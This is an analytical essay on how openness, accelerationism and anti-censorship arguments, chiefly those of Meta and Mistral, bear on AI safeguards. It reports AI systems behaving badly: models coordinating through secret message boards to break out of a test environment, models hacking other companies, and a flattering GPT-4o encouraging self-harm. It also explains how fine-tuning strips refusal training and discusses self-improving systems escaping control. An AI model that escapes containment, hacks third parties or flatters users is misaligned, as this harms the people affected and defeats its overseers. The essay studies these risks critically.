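# Openness, accelerationism and anti-censorship as reasons to reject AI safeguards

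## What AI safeguards are and which ones need control of the model

AI safeguards are measures meant to keep an AI model from causing serious harm. They include choices about training data, tests before release, filters on a running chatbot and legal duties for developers. A company may lack a safeguard because its engineers do not know of it, because it costs too much, or because the company rejects it on principle. How much the principle really excludes differs from one safeguard to the next.

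Developers and their allies appeal mainly to three commitments. Advocates of openness want developers to publish a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that anyone can run and alter the model. Meta and the French company Mistral are the best-known firms that advocate this. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argues in the company's August 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone* that safety comes from a balance of power among many holders of advanced AI. He said in an interview for Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) that centralization worries him more than any of the specific risks that others raise.

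Effective accelerationists (e/acc) hold that society should speed up technological progress, AI above all, because delay leads to deaths. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made this argument in a 2023 manifesto: "Any deceleration of AI will cost lives" (quoted in Fortune, 2023). He also called deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder", which Axios, in *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023), interpreted as including deaths caused by a pause in AI development.

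The third commitment is the view that safety filters are censorship. The main company that holds it is xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which makes the chatbot Grok and has belonged to SpaceX since February 2026. Musk wants a "maximally truth-seeking" AI, and Fortune (2025) described Grok as having fewer guardrails than some competitors. Critics dispute the use of the word "censorship". In *Censorship, public safety and the limits of free speech* (2026), the British fact-checking charity Full Fact contrasted Iran's internet blackout, which it called censorship, with the case of Grok and sexualised deepfakes.

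### Hosted, open-weight and open-source models

A hosted model runs on its developer's servers, and users reach it through a website, an app or an API (an interface that lets other programs send it requests). Every request passes through machines that the developer controls, so the developer can monitor use and bar bad actors, as TIME explained when Meta released a large Llama model in 2024. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, run it on their own or rented computers, and change it by fine-tuning, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples.

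The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sets out seven levels of access to a model, from fully closed to fully open. At the first, outsiders cannot use the model at all. The second allows use through an app, the third through an API, and the fourth through an API that also lets customers fine-tune the model. At the fifth, which includes Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1, anyone can download the weights. The sixth adds training data and code with restrictions on use, and the seventh removes those restrictions. A developer can release a closed model's weights at any time, but nobody can undo the release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a defining feature of open-weight models. The safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI produced the framework jointly.

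Many people call open-weight models "open source", but that term has stricter requirements. Under the Open Source Initiative's definition for AI, anyone must be free to use a system for any purpose without asking permission, and to study, modify and share it. The developer must also supply the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Developers may withhold data they cannot share if they describe it. Llama does not qualify because its licence is restrictive and Meta publishes the code for running the models but not for training them.

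For safeguards, the difference matters mostly in the licence. A clause that forbids weapons development is compatible with open weights but not with a freedom to use the system for any purpose. Such a clause gives the developer grounds for legal action against violators but no technical means of stopping them. The clause may also be lost when others upload modified copies, which Tse and colleagues note do not reliably keep the original restrictions.

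### While the developer builds the model

The earliest safeguard in a model's development is to leave dangerous material out of the training data. A developer worried about biological weapons might remove virology papers that would help someone make a virus more dangerous. This needs no control of the finished model, because a user cannot unlock knowledge the model never acquired. A user can still try to teach it the missing material or paste that material into a prompt. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of hostile fine-tuning, though whether that is enough depends on the attacker's resources. Filtering can also leave a model without some useful knowledge.

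Refusal training comes later and teaches the model to decline certain requests, such as one for bomb-making instructions. In the most common method, people rate the model's answers, and further training makes it more likely to give the kind they rated highly. The changes are stored in the weights, so every downloaded copy has them, whatever machine it runs on. They are also easy to remove. The UK government's AI Security Institute estimates in *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* that a few dozen training examples can undo even current methods designed to resist tampering within minutes. Refusal training therefore works without the developer's control only if the person holding the weights doesn't remove it.

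Developers also test for dangerous capabilities, and many tie the results to capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which they have promised to add safeguards or withhold a model. Version 1.1 of Meta's Frontier AI Framework had three levels of risk. Meta would release a model rated "moderate" with suitable precautions, would not release one rated "high", and would stop development of one rated "critical". xAI has based its thresholds on scores on public benchmarks for dangerous capabilities.

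A developer can test a model without hosting it. For an open-weight model, the developer needs the results before publishing the weights, because it can't act on them afterwards. The test must also cover what a skilled attacker could get the model to do by fine-tuning it, and a pass by the well-behaved version the developer releases is little evidence of that. Tse and colleagues conclude that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of measured ability than a hosted one.

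During this period the developer can secure the weights against theft, for instance by restricting which employees can copy them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, there was no confirmed public case of stolen weights as of December 2025, but research suggested that AI data centres might not withstand the most capable attackers. Of all the safeguards, this one depends most plainly on control, because protecting the weights from theft serves no purpose once the developer has published them.

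### At release and in use

A developer can withhold a model or release it in stages. Z.AI chose a staged release for GLM-5.3 in August 2026, citing the risk that people would use the model's abilities to cause harm. Vetted security partners first examined the model in controlled settings. Z.AI then offered broader access and an API, and released the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Until then, the safeguard works because the developer decides who can use the model. That protection ends when the developer releases the weights, although what it learned in the earlier stages may have changed the model or the decision to publish it.

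Filters are separate systems that check a model's inputs and outputs and block some of them. A filter might stop an answer that contains steps for making a nerve agent, even when the model's refusal training has failed. A developer can ship a filter alongside open weights, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) observes that users can trivially disable it. A shipped filter still prevents accidents, stops unsophisticated users and gives other companies something to build on, but a filter can stop determined users only if the model is hosted.

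Monitoring and account bans also require control of the model, even when the user is careless. If a customer repeatedly asks a hosted model for malicious software, the developer can notice the pattern and close the account. If that customer has downloaded the model, the developer can't see the requests or who is making them. A cloud company that runs open-weight models can still monitor its own customers, and a download site can check who its users are, but neither can monitor how a copy is used on a private machine.

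Recall and updates show the contrast most clearly, because OpenAI has released both hosted and open-weight models. In April 2025 it updated its hosted model GPT-4o, and outside evaluators then found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have done the same for users' copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading from Hugging Face more than three million times a month, according to Casper and colleagues. The developer of an open-weight model can take down its own copy, which slows the spread, and publish a repaired version, but users might not install it.

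People can still get around a hosted model's safeguards with prompts called jailbreaks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a crowdsourced effort that gathered more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. Customers with permission to fine-tune a hosted model can sometimes train away its refusals too. But the developer of a hosted model can respond once it notices the problem.

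That ability matters more because open-weight models are not far behind the best hosted ones in cyber skills. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports an analysis by the UK AI Security Institute that put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten.

### Measures that bind the company

Some safeguards apply to the developer rather than the running model. The simplest is publishing safety reports, in which a company might describe which dangerous capabilities it tested for, how it tested for them, and what it found. A company can publish such reports for any kind of model.

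Outside review does not need a hosted model either, and open weights make it easier in one respect. An auditor with the weights can test how the model behaves after hostile fine-tuning, which an auditor limited to a chatbot cannot do. The UK AI Security Institute ranks such full-access audits and the curation of training data as the two most important techniques for open-weight models. A developer can grant that access privately before release. Publication gives it to every researcher, but too late for their findings to affect whether the model is released.

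A developer can also pause development, for example by halting a training run when tests suggest that the model could soon help a novice build a weapon. This requires authority only over the company's own computers and staff, so a firm that has published every earlier model can still pause work on the next, although the pause doesn't affect models already in circulation.

Whether a legal duty requires control of the model depends on what it demands. California's SB 53 requires developers to be transparent about their safety frameworks and to report incidents. The EU AI Act, in force since 2024, places safety duties on the makers of the most advanced general-purpose models, who can use a voluntary 2025 Code of Practice to show how they comply. A company can publish a framework or evaluate a model however it releases the model. Tracking serious incidents is harder with open weights, because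 the developer has no usage records and depends on other people to report what went wrong. No developer that publishes its weights could obey a law requiring it to cut off dangerous users.

### Ruling out, opposing and tolerating

These differences allow a more exact comparison than asking whether a company is for or against safety. A commitment rules out a measure if nobody can hold the commitment and also apply the measure. People who hold the commitment oppose a measure if they argue against it even though the two are compatible. They tolerate a measure if they accept it or use it themselves.

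A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot enforce effective account bans for that model. It can expel people from its own hosted service, but they can download the weights and carry on, regardless of the developer's goodwill or spending. Data filtering is compatible with publication because the developer does it before the weights exist, and people can download a filtered model as freely as an unfiltered one. An advocate of openness who declines to filter must therefore have another reason, perhaps the cost or a belief that biologists need the knowledge. This is opposition to the safeguard, and evidence about its benefits and drawbacks could change it.

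The grade also depends on how far the commitment to openness goes. Someone who believes that developers must publish every model cannot withhold one, but Zuckerberg's position leaves room for withholding. In July 2025 he acknowledged that the risks of more advanced AI would call for selectivity, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful about what we choose to open-source'*, and his 2026 essay promises to release "some" open models. He argues against any policy that would slow American releases, even by a month. This counts as opposition, because weights released a month later are just as public. He tolerates review by his own board. Under the plan in the same essay, Meta's independent directors approve the safety criteria for releases and check whether each model meets them.

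## Meta's case: open weights as a check on concentrated power

Zuckerberg set out Meta's case in three texts between July 2024 and August 2026. In the first, he defended publishing weights as the safer way to develop AI. By the third, he had a broader aim, to give everyone access to "superintelligence" (AI more capable than any human), and open weights had become one of several ways to achieve it. A company can give everyone access to a model without publishing its weights, so not every argument for the broader aim supports open weights.

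### The 2024 letter and the 2025 note

Zuckerberg's letter of July 2024, *Open Source AI is the Path Forward*, gave several reasons to think open models safer than closed ones. Outsiders can examine an open model and find faults that its developer missed. Keeping weights secret would also do little to stop China from getting them, he argued, because foreign spies are skilled and most technology companies guard their models poorly. On deliberate misuse he relied on the greater resources of governments and large institutions. If everyone has models of a similar generation, institutions with more computing power "will be able to check bad actors with less compute", in a passage quoted in Engadget's *Is Mark Zuckerberg flip flopping on open source AI?*

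These reasons differ in strength. Scrutiny helps with accidental faults, although a fix may not reach existing copies. The point about theft is strongest for hostile states. But theft gives a model only to the thief and whoever the thief shares it with, while publication makes it available to everyone, including people who could never have stolen it. The argument about misuse assumes that extra computing power provides protection. That is plausible for finding software flaws but less so for stopping a disease, which also takes drugs and hospitals.

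Zuckerberg never promised to publish everything. He said on a podcast in 2024 that a significant change in AI capabilities might make it unsafe to open a model, Nolan reports. Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, the July 2025 note in which he promised to be selective, cited "novel safety concerns". On an earnings call the same day, he denied that his thinking had particularly changed and added two reasons unrelated to safety for holding models back: some had become too large for most people to run, and publishing them might mainly help competitors.

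### The balance-of-power argument

Zuckerberg previewed his 2026 argument in a *Wall Street Journal* opinion piece in late July, according to the Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026). Meta published the full version, *The Future is for Everyone*, on 10 August. Its central reasoning has five steps:

1. People's values conflict, and no technology can serve all of them at once.
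2. A single superintelligence would have to favour some people's values over others', so it could not be benevolent to everyone.
3. People and institutions with competing interests check one another, as they do in democratic government.
4. The way to make AI safe is therefore to spread it among many people and businesses, with a balance of power that favours individuals.
5. The most dangerous course is for leading labs to train powerful models and keep them for themselves, whatever safety reasons they give.

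Zuckerberg supports the fourth step with a thought experiment. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win in court even when wrong on the merits. If everyone had one, courts would deliver justice more fairly than they do today, when one side can often afford better lawyers. He reasons the same way about hacking. If only one party had superintelligent cyber skills, it could break into almost any system, but if everyone had them, people would use them to repair and strengthen their systems.

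Equal access may produce safety less easily outside a courtroom. Opposing lawyers use the same skills, argue in turn and answer to a judge who can throw out a bad case. An attacker on the internet chooses the time and the target, and the defender may not know an attack has begun. The lawyer example therefore illustrates the claim but doesn't establish it for weapons or software.

Zuckerberg also redefines alignment, the field's word for making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He says most labs treat it as a way to enforce a central set of values, and gives the example of a model that refused to help draft a letter to a school's prospective parents on the grounds that standardized testing is unethical. He says Meta's agents should instead share the goals and values of the person using them, but immediately adds that "of course there are important legal and safety boundaries".

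That qualification limits which safeguards the argument can rule out. Conflicting values are a good reason to stop a model from refusing on contested moral questions such as standardized testing, where a company that imposes its own answer on billions of users has a lot of influence. But they give no reason to remove refusals that nearly everybody wants, such as refusing to help a stranger make a nerve agent.

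Wide access also doesn't require open weights. A hosted service could give billions of people agents that serve their different goals while its developer still filtered requests and banned dangerous users. Publishing the weights has a further benefit only if the host is a danger, because it might cut people off, read their conversations or change the model against their wishes. Zuckerberg's reasoning suggests that danger, since he distrusts any small group that controls superintelligence.

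A critique in Tech Policy Press disputes an earlier step in the essay's argument, that serving each person's goals produces a good society. It argues that people who rely on private agents may stop building ties with one another, and that diversity also requires encounters between people. This objection applies to personal agents in general, whether hosted or open.

### What Zuckerberg opposes and what he accepts

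In the essay, Zuckerberg opposes limits on the capabilities that individuals can use. He thinks such limits lead to centralization and asks governments and labs to be "extremely careful" about them, without ruling them out. He also opposes policies that delay American releases, because labs copy one another within months and even a two-month lead is therefore valuable. He rejects restricting foreign open models because he thinks that would leave Americans with worse AI. He would rather make American open models the best in the world, so he wants looser rules on training data and laws that allow distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs.

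Zuckerberg accepts a longer list of measures. He thinks labs should keep working to reduce biological and chemical risks in their models, and should help police identify people who try to misuse them. He thinks governments should control the physical production and distribution of harmful materials and keep the export controls that limit China's access to advanced chips. He also wants labs to give the US government intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training, and to send technical staff with them, so that the government could find and fix weaknesses in critical systems before the public gets the finished model. He would also like an industry-wide version of the review by Meta's board.

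Some of these concessions go further than his slogans suggest. He allows that the government might have "some period of advantage in using advanced systems", during which the public would briefly not have them. He also writes that when American labs are more than a few months ahead, taking longer to deal with new risks may produce safer results. He objects to fixed review periods and lost time, so a staged release that causes little delay is compatible with everything he says.

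Zuckerberg made his position clearer in September 2026, when he disagreed with Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Musk, who had all called for "pacing" AI development (Yank-Jacobs, *Mark Zuckerberg's race to the bottom*, 2026). He argued that each company should ensure that its own technology is safe (ABC News, *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach*, 2026). He accepted that companies could pause development over safety concerns (The Express Tribune, *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown*, 2026), and said that Meta had delayed its own Muse for months (Business Times, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse for Months*, 2026). He is therefore alarmed by even a month's delay if it binds American labs as a group, but accepts a longer one if a company chooses it. Dawn Song, Meta's vice president of AI research, sees slowdowns differently.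 In July, she was among more than 1,100 employees of AI companies who signed a statement asking the US government to develop a framework for slowing the pace.

In the essay, Zuckerberg says he wants personal agents to have a fully private mode in which neither Meta nor any other provider can see a user's information. This weakens a safeguard even for models that Meta hosts. Automatic filters could in principle still run, but Meta's staff could not read a suspicious user's requests or pass them to the police. Zuckerberg does not explain how this fits with helping police identify misuse. The conflict comes from his commitment to privacy rather than from publishing weights.

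### Access to a model and power over it

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who has spent decades arguing for decentralised AI, agreed with Zuckerberg's goal but disputed his way of reaching it. On the day the essay appeared, Goertzel replied that a balance of power among a system's users is different from a balance of power over the system (Shimabukuro, 2026). If every personal agent runs on Meta's infrastructure under Meta's licences, people get access but Meta keeps the power, an arrangement he called "home ownership in a company town".

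Facebook's history offers a precedent. In the Lowy Institute's *No, Mark Zuckerberg, the future is not (yet) for everyone*, the information scholar Brendan Luyt questions the assumption that broad access is good in itself, citing Myanmar, where UN investigators documented Facebook's role in spreading hate speech. Many people there could post, but one company controlled what the platform amplified and how well it was moderated.

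Unequal computing power creates a similar problem. Yank-Jacobs notes that Meta is one of five companies that together own two-thirds of the world's AI computing power. Zuckerberg compares a world in which a few hold superintelligence with one in which everybody does. PPC Land observes that he leaves out the case where everyone has access but some can run far more of it than others. His own plan would produce that case, since users would get a free version and could bid for more computing power in an auction.

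Meta's best reply is to publish weights. On the same day as the essay, it released Muse Glimmer, a model small enough to run on a personal computer. Anyone who has downloaded it can use it without Meta's permission. For people who stay on Meta's servers, Zuckerberg points to the private mode, an auction that he says will guarantee everyone the lowest possible price, and competition from other labs. He also concedes that no one person should decide how superintelligence reaches the public, which is why he gives the board its role.

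The reply works for models that Meta publishes and that people can afford to run. It covers much less of what Meta plans to offer, because Zuckerberg promises to open only "some" models and expects billions of people to use Meta's agents as a service. The board's role helps somewhat, though he acknowledges that Meta remains founder-controlled. He maintains that balance of power is the foundation of safety. That argument supports publishing Meta's strongest models as well, but he has not committed Meta to doing so.

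Some supporters of open models share the worry about Meta. In *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026), Matt Lane of the digital rights group Fight for the Future says Zuckerberg is right about the importance of open-source AI. But he says that if everyone used systems designed by Meta, only Meta would benefit, even if the systems were fully open. Lane wants support for open models from outside the large companies, so that many open models compete.

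### LeCun's argument from a free press

Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, has his own argument for openness, which does not depend on Meta. He made it while he worked there, as Analytics India Magazine's *'AI Platforms will Control What Everybody Sees'* shows, and has repeated it since leaving to start AMI Labs.

LeCun gave a full version in a keynote at the United Nations in June 2026, which Belshaw (2026) transcribed in *On the importance of Open Source AI*. LeCun argues that people increasingly get their information through AI assistants and will soon get nearly all of it that way. No assistant can be unbiased, so if a handful of American and Chinese companies own all the assistants, their biases will shape what everybody reads, which endangers democracy and cultural diversity. People need many different assistants, he says, for the same reason they need many newspapers. Most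 countries can't afford to build a leading model, so the only way to get that variety is an open model that anyone can adapt.

LeCun is trying to build a common model through Project Tapestry, which he started with colleagues at the AI Alliance, a nonprofit that promotes open-source AI. Countries and institutions would each train on their own cultural material and share the resulting model parameters but not the data. They could then fine-tune the common model for their own populations. LeCun told the UN audience that he had tried to interest Meta's leadership in playing an important role, but the idea "didn't quite fly". His plan answers Goertzel's objection better than Zuckerberg's plan does, because no single company would own the result.

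LeCun's argument is a strong case for good open models, but it does not require developers to publish every capability. A country can have a varied press without newspapers that explain how to make a virus more dangerous, and it can have varied AI assistants whose developers left that material out of training. LeCun can reply that people "will just use the best system that's around", so an open model that falls too far behind would leave the companies in control. This is a good objection to withholding a model because it is generally capable, but a much weaker one to removing a narrow body of dangerous knowledge that few users would miss.

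His case against restricting access also depends on the claim that people greatly overstate the dangers. He compares limits on AI to fifteenth-century limits on the printing press and calls them "medieval obscurantism". In November 2026 he accused Amodei of exaggerating the dangers of open models so that governments would ban them, according to Faisal (2026), in *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist' in Open-Weights Feud*. Anthropic says it never sought a ban. LeCun was replying to a video of Amodei telling the US Congress in 2023 that nobody can monitor released weights or take them back. LeCun's accusation is about Amodei's motives, but Amodei's description of released weights is accurate regardless of them.

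The printing comparison also leaves out AI agents, which can do much of the work that a book's reader would have to do themselves. LeCun told the UN that language models mostly store and repeat knowledge and can invent new things only in coding and mathematics. But coding is the skill a hacker needs, so his account of what the models do well includes one of the main dangers.

### Whether a balance among users keeps the AI under control

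Zuckerberg's argument concerns power among people, but many critics worry about whether people can control AI systems at all. In Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon*, Casey Newton, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, objects that Zuckerberg's essay turns safety into a question of who holds power over AI, when the more urgent problem is controlling the systems. He cites OpenAI models that had used secret message boards to coordinate a breakout from their test environment. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the AI safety nonprofit Future of Life Institute, told Chan and Ortutay that AI models, including Meta's own, had hacked other companies on at least three occasions. He asked why Meta thought anyone could control something far more capable.

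Competing agents check one another only if they actually pursue their users' different goals. Agents built on the same model may share a hidden fault, and a billion copies would then be much less diverse than a billion people. Zuckerberg partly acknowledges this problem, saying the balance would be stronger if several labs offered models with different values.

His main reply is that people won't trust agents that act against their interests with sensitive tasks, so a lab has to solve alignment before billions of people will adopt its agents. Once billions of people are using and scrutinising them, he writes, "we will have solved alignment to individuals' interests". *Meta chief pushes back on AI slowdown calls* (Kitson, 2026) reports that in September he added that this need for trust gives labs a strong commercial incentive to solve alignment, reinforced by legal liability.

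The incentive should eliminate agents that visibly fail their users. But wide adoption shows only that people trust an agent, and people can trust an agent that doesn't deserve it. The flattering version of GPT-4o reached the public before outside evaluators discovered its faults. Customers also have little reason to reject an agent that serves them well while harming others, for instance by breaking into a third party's computers to finish a job. Liability addresses that case, but only after the harm and only if the victim can find someone able to pay.

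Zuckerberg is most candid in the essay about AI systems that improve themselves. He thinks a lab that doesn't devote substantial computing power to self-improvement will fall behind, and he accepts that a self-improving system is by definition pursuing its own goals. He writes that such a system might get 100 times as much intelligence from each unit of electricity and end up more powerful than everyone else combined. To prevent this, he says, labs should commit the "significant majority" of their computing power to goals that people set.

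A majority of the world's computing power may be far too little to keep a self-improving system in check. Suppose the system has a share *s* of the world's computing power and uses it *k* times as efficiently as everyone else. Its share of effective computing power is then *ks* / (*ks* + 1 − *s*). At Zuckerberg's figure of *k* = 100, a system with 10% of the hardware would have about 92% of the effective total, and one with only about 1% would equal everyone else combined.

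Zuckerberg can reply that the advantage would not stay at 100, because several labs might reach this stage together and labs copy innovations quickly. If the gains spread, *k* falls towards 1 and a majority of the hardware is enough. But rivals would have to catch up before the leading system can use its advantage, and he offers no way to ensure that they do. He admits that "it is not clear that there is any way to expect benevolence" from systems that people don't direct. His remaining safeguard, an exception to his opposition to collective action, is for all labs to watch such systems closely and "coordinate and adjust" at any sign of harmful behaviour. He doesn't specify what would count as a sign.

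LeCun told Forlini (2026), for *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that the agents in the recent incidents did what people had asked of them and that the labs had built "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes, the closed environments that should have contained them. He considers such incidents entirely preventable. He may be right about a lab that controls its own machines. But once a model's weights are public, containment depends on everyone who runs a copy, and some of them will build worse sandboxes than OpenAI did, or none.

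### Changing course on biology after harm appears

Zuckerberg is more cautious about biological and chemical weapons than about hacking, and calls for humility because there are few precedents. People have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely caused serious trouble with them, perhaps because doing so is less profitable than cyberattacks. If "harmful examples emerge", he writes, "then we should adjust our strategy".

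Newton objects that Zuckerberg never explains how he would handle a harm "we can't iterate our way out of", such as an engineered pandemic. French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* reports that LeCun, speaking at the VivaTech conference, dismissed disaster scenarios by saying that email brought spam and scams and that people fixed those too. His comparison has the same weakness, because engineers can improve their filters after each small harm from spam, whereas a pandemic might do enormous damage the first time. Open weights make this problem worse, because a developer that changes its strategy can apply the change only to later models.

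The historical record of attacks is also a weaker guide to the future than it looks. Attacks may have been rare because few people had both the skill and the wish to carry them out, and a model that supplies the skill would enlarge that group.

In Meta's defence, Zuckerberg wants labs to reduce these risks in their models now, before anyone dies, and governments to restrict dangerous materials and speed up the approval of treatments. He expects materials to be easier to control than knowledge. "Harmful examples" could also include a failed attempt or an alarming test result. On that reading, Meta could filter its training data, test each model before release and withhold one that failed, without giving up its commitment to openness. But the essay, unlike version 1.1 of the company's release framework, doesn't set a level of risk at which Meta should withhold a model.

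## Mistral's case: models as neutral tools, with rules for their uses

Arthur Mensch, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix founded Mistral in April 2023. The company publishes weights, as Meta does, but Mensch, its chief executive, doesn't argue that spreading AI widely will make it safe. He treats a model as a general-purpose tool and holds that safety depends on the products people build with it. Mistral's first model drew criticism on this point.

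### The release of Mistral 7B

Mistral released Mistral 7B, a language model with about seven billion weights, in late September 2023. It posted a torrent link, which let people download the model from one another, so nobody could remove every copy. Mistral AI's *Mistral 7B* (2023) announced that people could use the model "without restrictions". The company also supplied a version fine-tuned for chat.

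The safety researcher Paul Röttger compiled 178 questions and the model's answers. 404 Media's *$260 Million AI Company Releases Undeletable Chatbot* describes his list and the outlet's own tests. The model explained how to kill one's wife and discussed the benefits of ethnic cleansing, but when asked "How do I beat my wife?", it declined and suggested a therapist.

Röttger's main complaint was that Mistral had said nothing about safety. He said it had either run no safety evaluations or decided not to release them, and that a company that meant to share an unmoderated model should have said so from the start. Mistral then added a note to its release page saying that the chat version had no "moderation mechanism" and that the company hoped to work with the community on guardrails.

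About a week after the release, Mensch told a conference that the decision "was not a mistake", according to Sifted's *It is up to developers — not builders — to make AI safe* (2023). He thought the best way to ensure safety was to create a model that could answer any prompt and then instruct it on which ones to answer. He said "the application maker" was responsible for safe distribution, and model companies should provide the tools for adding guardrails.

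This explains why the model had no filter, but it doesn't answer Röttger's criticism. If application makers are responsible for safety, they need to know how the unrestricted model behaves, and Mistral was in the best position to tell them.

### The argument for regulating applications

Mensch told the same conference that a model was "almost as a programming language", which people can use to write useful software or malware. He applied the comparison to law in November 2023, when the EU was considering duties for the makers of general-purpose models. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2023), he argued that malware has not led anyone to regulate C, and that governments instead ban the malware and strengthen networks. He accepted that language models work at "a higher level of abstraction" than C but saw nothing in their behaviour that justified different rules.

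Mensch gave a fuller account in a podcast interview summarised by TubeGraph. He argued that regulators should treat AI as a matter of product safety, asking what a product should do and whether it does it. They should put pressure on the companies that sell applications, which would then demand better models from their suppliers. Mensch called this "second order pressure". He objected to rules that require evaluations of models trained with more than a set amount of computation, although he said that Mistral already tested its models, including by red-teaming (attacking them to find faults).

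Other supporters of this approach worry about who could afford to make models. The AI researcher Jeremy Howard, quoted by Willison (2024), argued that a model's creator cannot prevent every harmful use of it, just as a web browser's developer cannot. He said that if the law made creators liable, only big businesses with large legal teams could build general-purpose models. Mensch similarly told a French parliamentary inquiry under oath in May 2026 that Mistral could afford a compliance team of five, but that the rules would frighten off a new founder (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 42*, 2026).

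The cost argument is stronger against some model rules than others. A threshold based on size spares the small developers that Howard and Mensch want to protect. Moving the duties to applications may also burden smaller firms, because many companies that build on a model have less money than its developer. These companies also know less about the model, as the Future of Life Institute argues in *Protect the EU AI Act*.

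Rules for uses are also hard to apply to a tool that has no fixed use. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act followed the principle Mensch favours: it set strict duties for software that screens job applicants and none for a spam filter. Uuk (2026), in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act*, explains that the proposal did not fully anticipate general-purpose models that could support thousands of applications. A witness in Canada's parliament said that nobody could count all the uses of such a system and that some extreme risks come "irreducibly" from the model (openparliament.ca).

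Second-order pressure should work well when the model's faults hurt the application maker. A bank whose chatbot gives customers false advice may face lawsuits, so it will pay for a more reliable model. But the bank loses nothing if a stranger downloads the same model and uses it to attack a hospital, so it has no reason to demand that the developer prevent such attacks.

### Models that Europe can run itself

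Mensch's other main argument is sovereignty. In 2023 he presented it partly as a business opportunity, telling Sifted's conference that many European companies would not want to rely on American providers. In 2026 he warned the parliamentary inquiry that Europe could become a "vassal state". He said that anyone who puts AI into an essential service must be sure that nobody can cut off access, and that this applies especially to armies, which now use AI in their operations centres. He also said that France could not let Anthropic's model Mythos scan its army's code. The Decoder's *Mistral CEO Arthur Mensch warns France* reports that he called this kind of dependence nearly impossible to reverse.

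In July 2026 he made a related argument to businesses, warning that providers of closed models keep their customers' data and compete with those customers (Stan, 2026, *Mistral CEO*). Lample told Ortiz that companies can build cyber defences on open weights without fearing that the provider will suddenly retire the model (Ortiz, 2026, *Why Mistral's 1T model is a hedge against lock-in*).

The same independence protects a criminal who has the weights, but sovereignty doesn't require publishing them to everyone. When Mistral launched Medium 3 in May 2025, it kept the weights closed but let customers run the model on their own machines (Willison, 2025). A ministry with such a copy would not depend on Mistral's servers, and Mistral would still know who had the model. A developer can therefore support sovereignty and still vet customers before giving them a dangerous model.

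Mensch told the inquiry that another reason for publishing weights was to decentralise the market and displace established companies. He and his co-founders had seen an oligopoly forming while they worked for large American firms. Zuckerberg has a similar concern about concentrated power, but Mensch does not share his claim that a balance of power keeps AI safe. Evidence that wide access helps attackers more than defenders would damage Zuckerberg's central argument, but Mensch could accept it and still say that governments should regulate and punish harmful uses.

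The sovereignty argument is also hard to reconcile with the idea that models are neutral tools. Mensch told the inquiry that models have "a certain politics", shape culture and language, and make choices in the code they write. He gave this as one reason Europe shouldn't import all of its models. He said Mistral tries to make its models follow instructions with as little bias as possible, but he didn't claim to have solved the problem of bias. If developers' choices affect so much of what a model does, developers bear more responsibility than the makers of a programming language do.

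### What Mistral publishes now

Mistral has continued to release strong models with open weights. It published Large 3 in December 2025 and Medium 3.5, which has 128 billion parameters, in April 2026. It released a public preview of Large 4, which has one trillion parameters, on 6 October, and companies could download the model by the end of the month, according to Euronews' *Mistral releases latest AI model for download* (2026). Ortiz reports that Mistral describes Large 4 as strong at both offensive and defensive cybersecurity.

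Mistral now supplies some of the tools that Mensch said model makers should give developers. Mistral AI's *Models Overview* lists separate models for moderation, safety filtering and policy checks. Mensch told the inquiry that Mistral has a safety and security team and gives customers tools to check what their applications do.

Mistral also sets rules for its own products. Its *Usage Policy* prohibits harmful misinformation, invasions of privacy and unqualified professional advice, among other things, and allows the company to suspend violators. Its *Additional Terms* allow it to monitor use by automated means, but neither monitoring nor suspension applies to downloaded copies of its models.

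Mistral's public safety documents are less detailed. Searches found no Mistral safety framework with capability thresholds, and no model card for Large 4 reporting tests for dangerous capabilities. Such documents may exist, and Mistral may run tests without publishing the results. ConductAtlas' *Mistral Medium 3.5 model card*, an automated summary, says that model's card covers its abilities, access and price. For Large 3, NVIDIA's *mistralai / mistral-large-3-675b-instruct-2512* lists the training and testing data as undisclosed and tells companies to run further tests for their own uses.

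Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 3.0* classifies Large 3 as a "General Purpose AI Model", without the "systemic risk" label that the AI Act uses for the most advanced models. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the safety chapter of the EU Code of Practice covers only the duties attached to that label. Under Mistral's classification, the chapter therefore doesn't apply to Large 3.

Mistral could publish thresholds and test results without contradicting anything Mensch says about responsibility. A manufacturer can test a tool, tell buyers what it found and still leave them responsible for how they use it. Without such results, an application maker can't easily tell which dangers it has taken on.

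### What the tool view rules out

Mensch's position is compatible with most safeguards applied after a model leaves the developer. For example, a company that builds a medical chatbot can filter its answers, hire auditors and accept liability for injuries. The position also allows for Mistral monitoring its own service and banning users. Mistral even withheld the weights of Medium 3, although it didn't present that as a safety measure.

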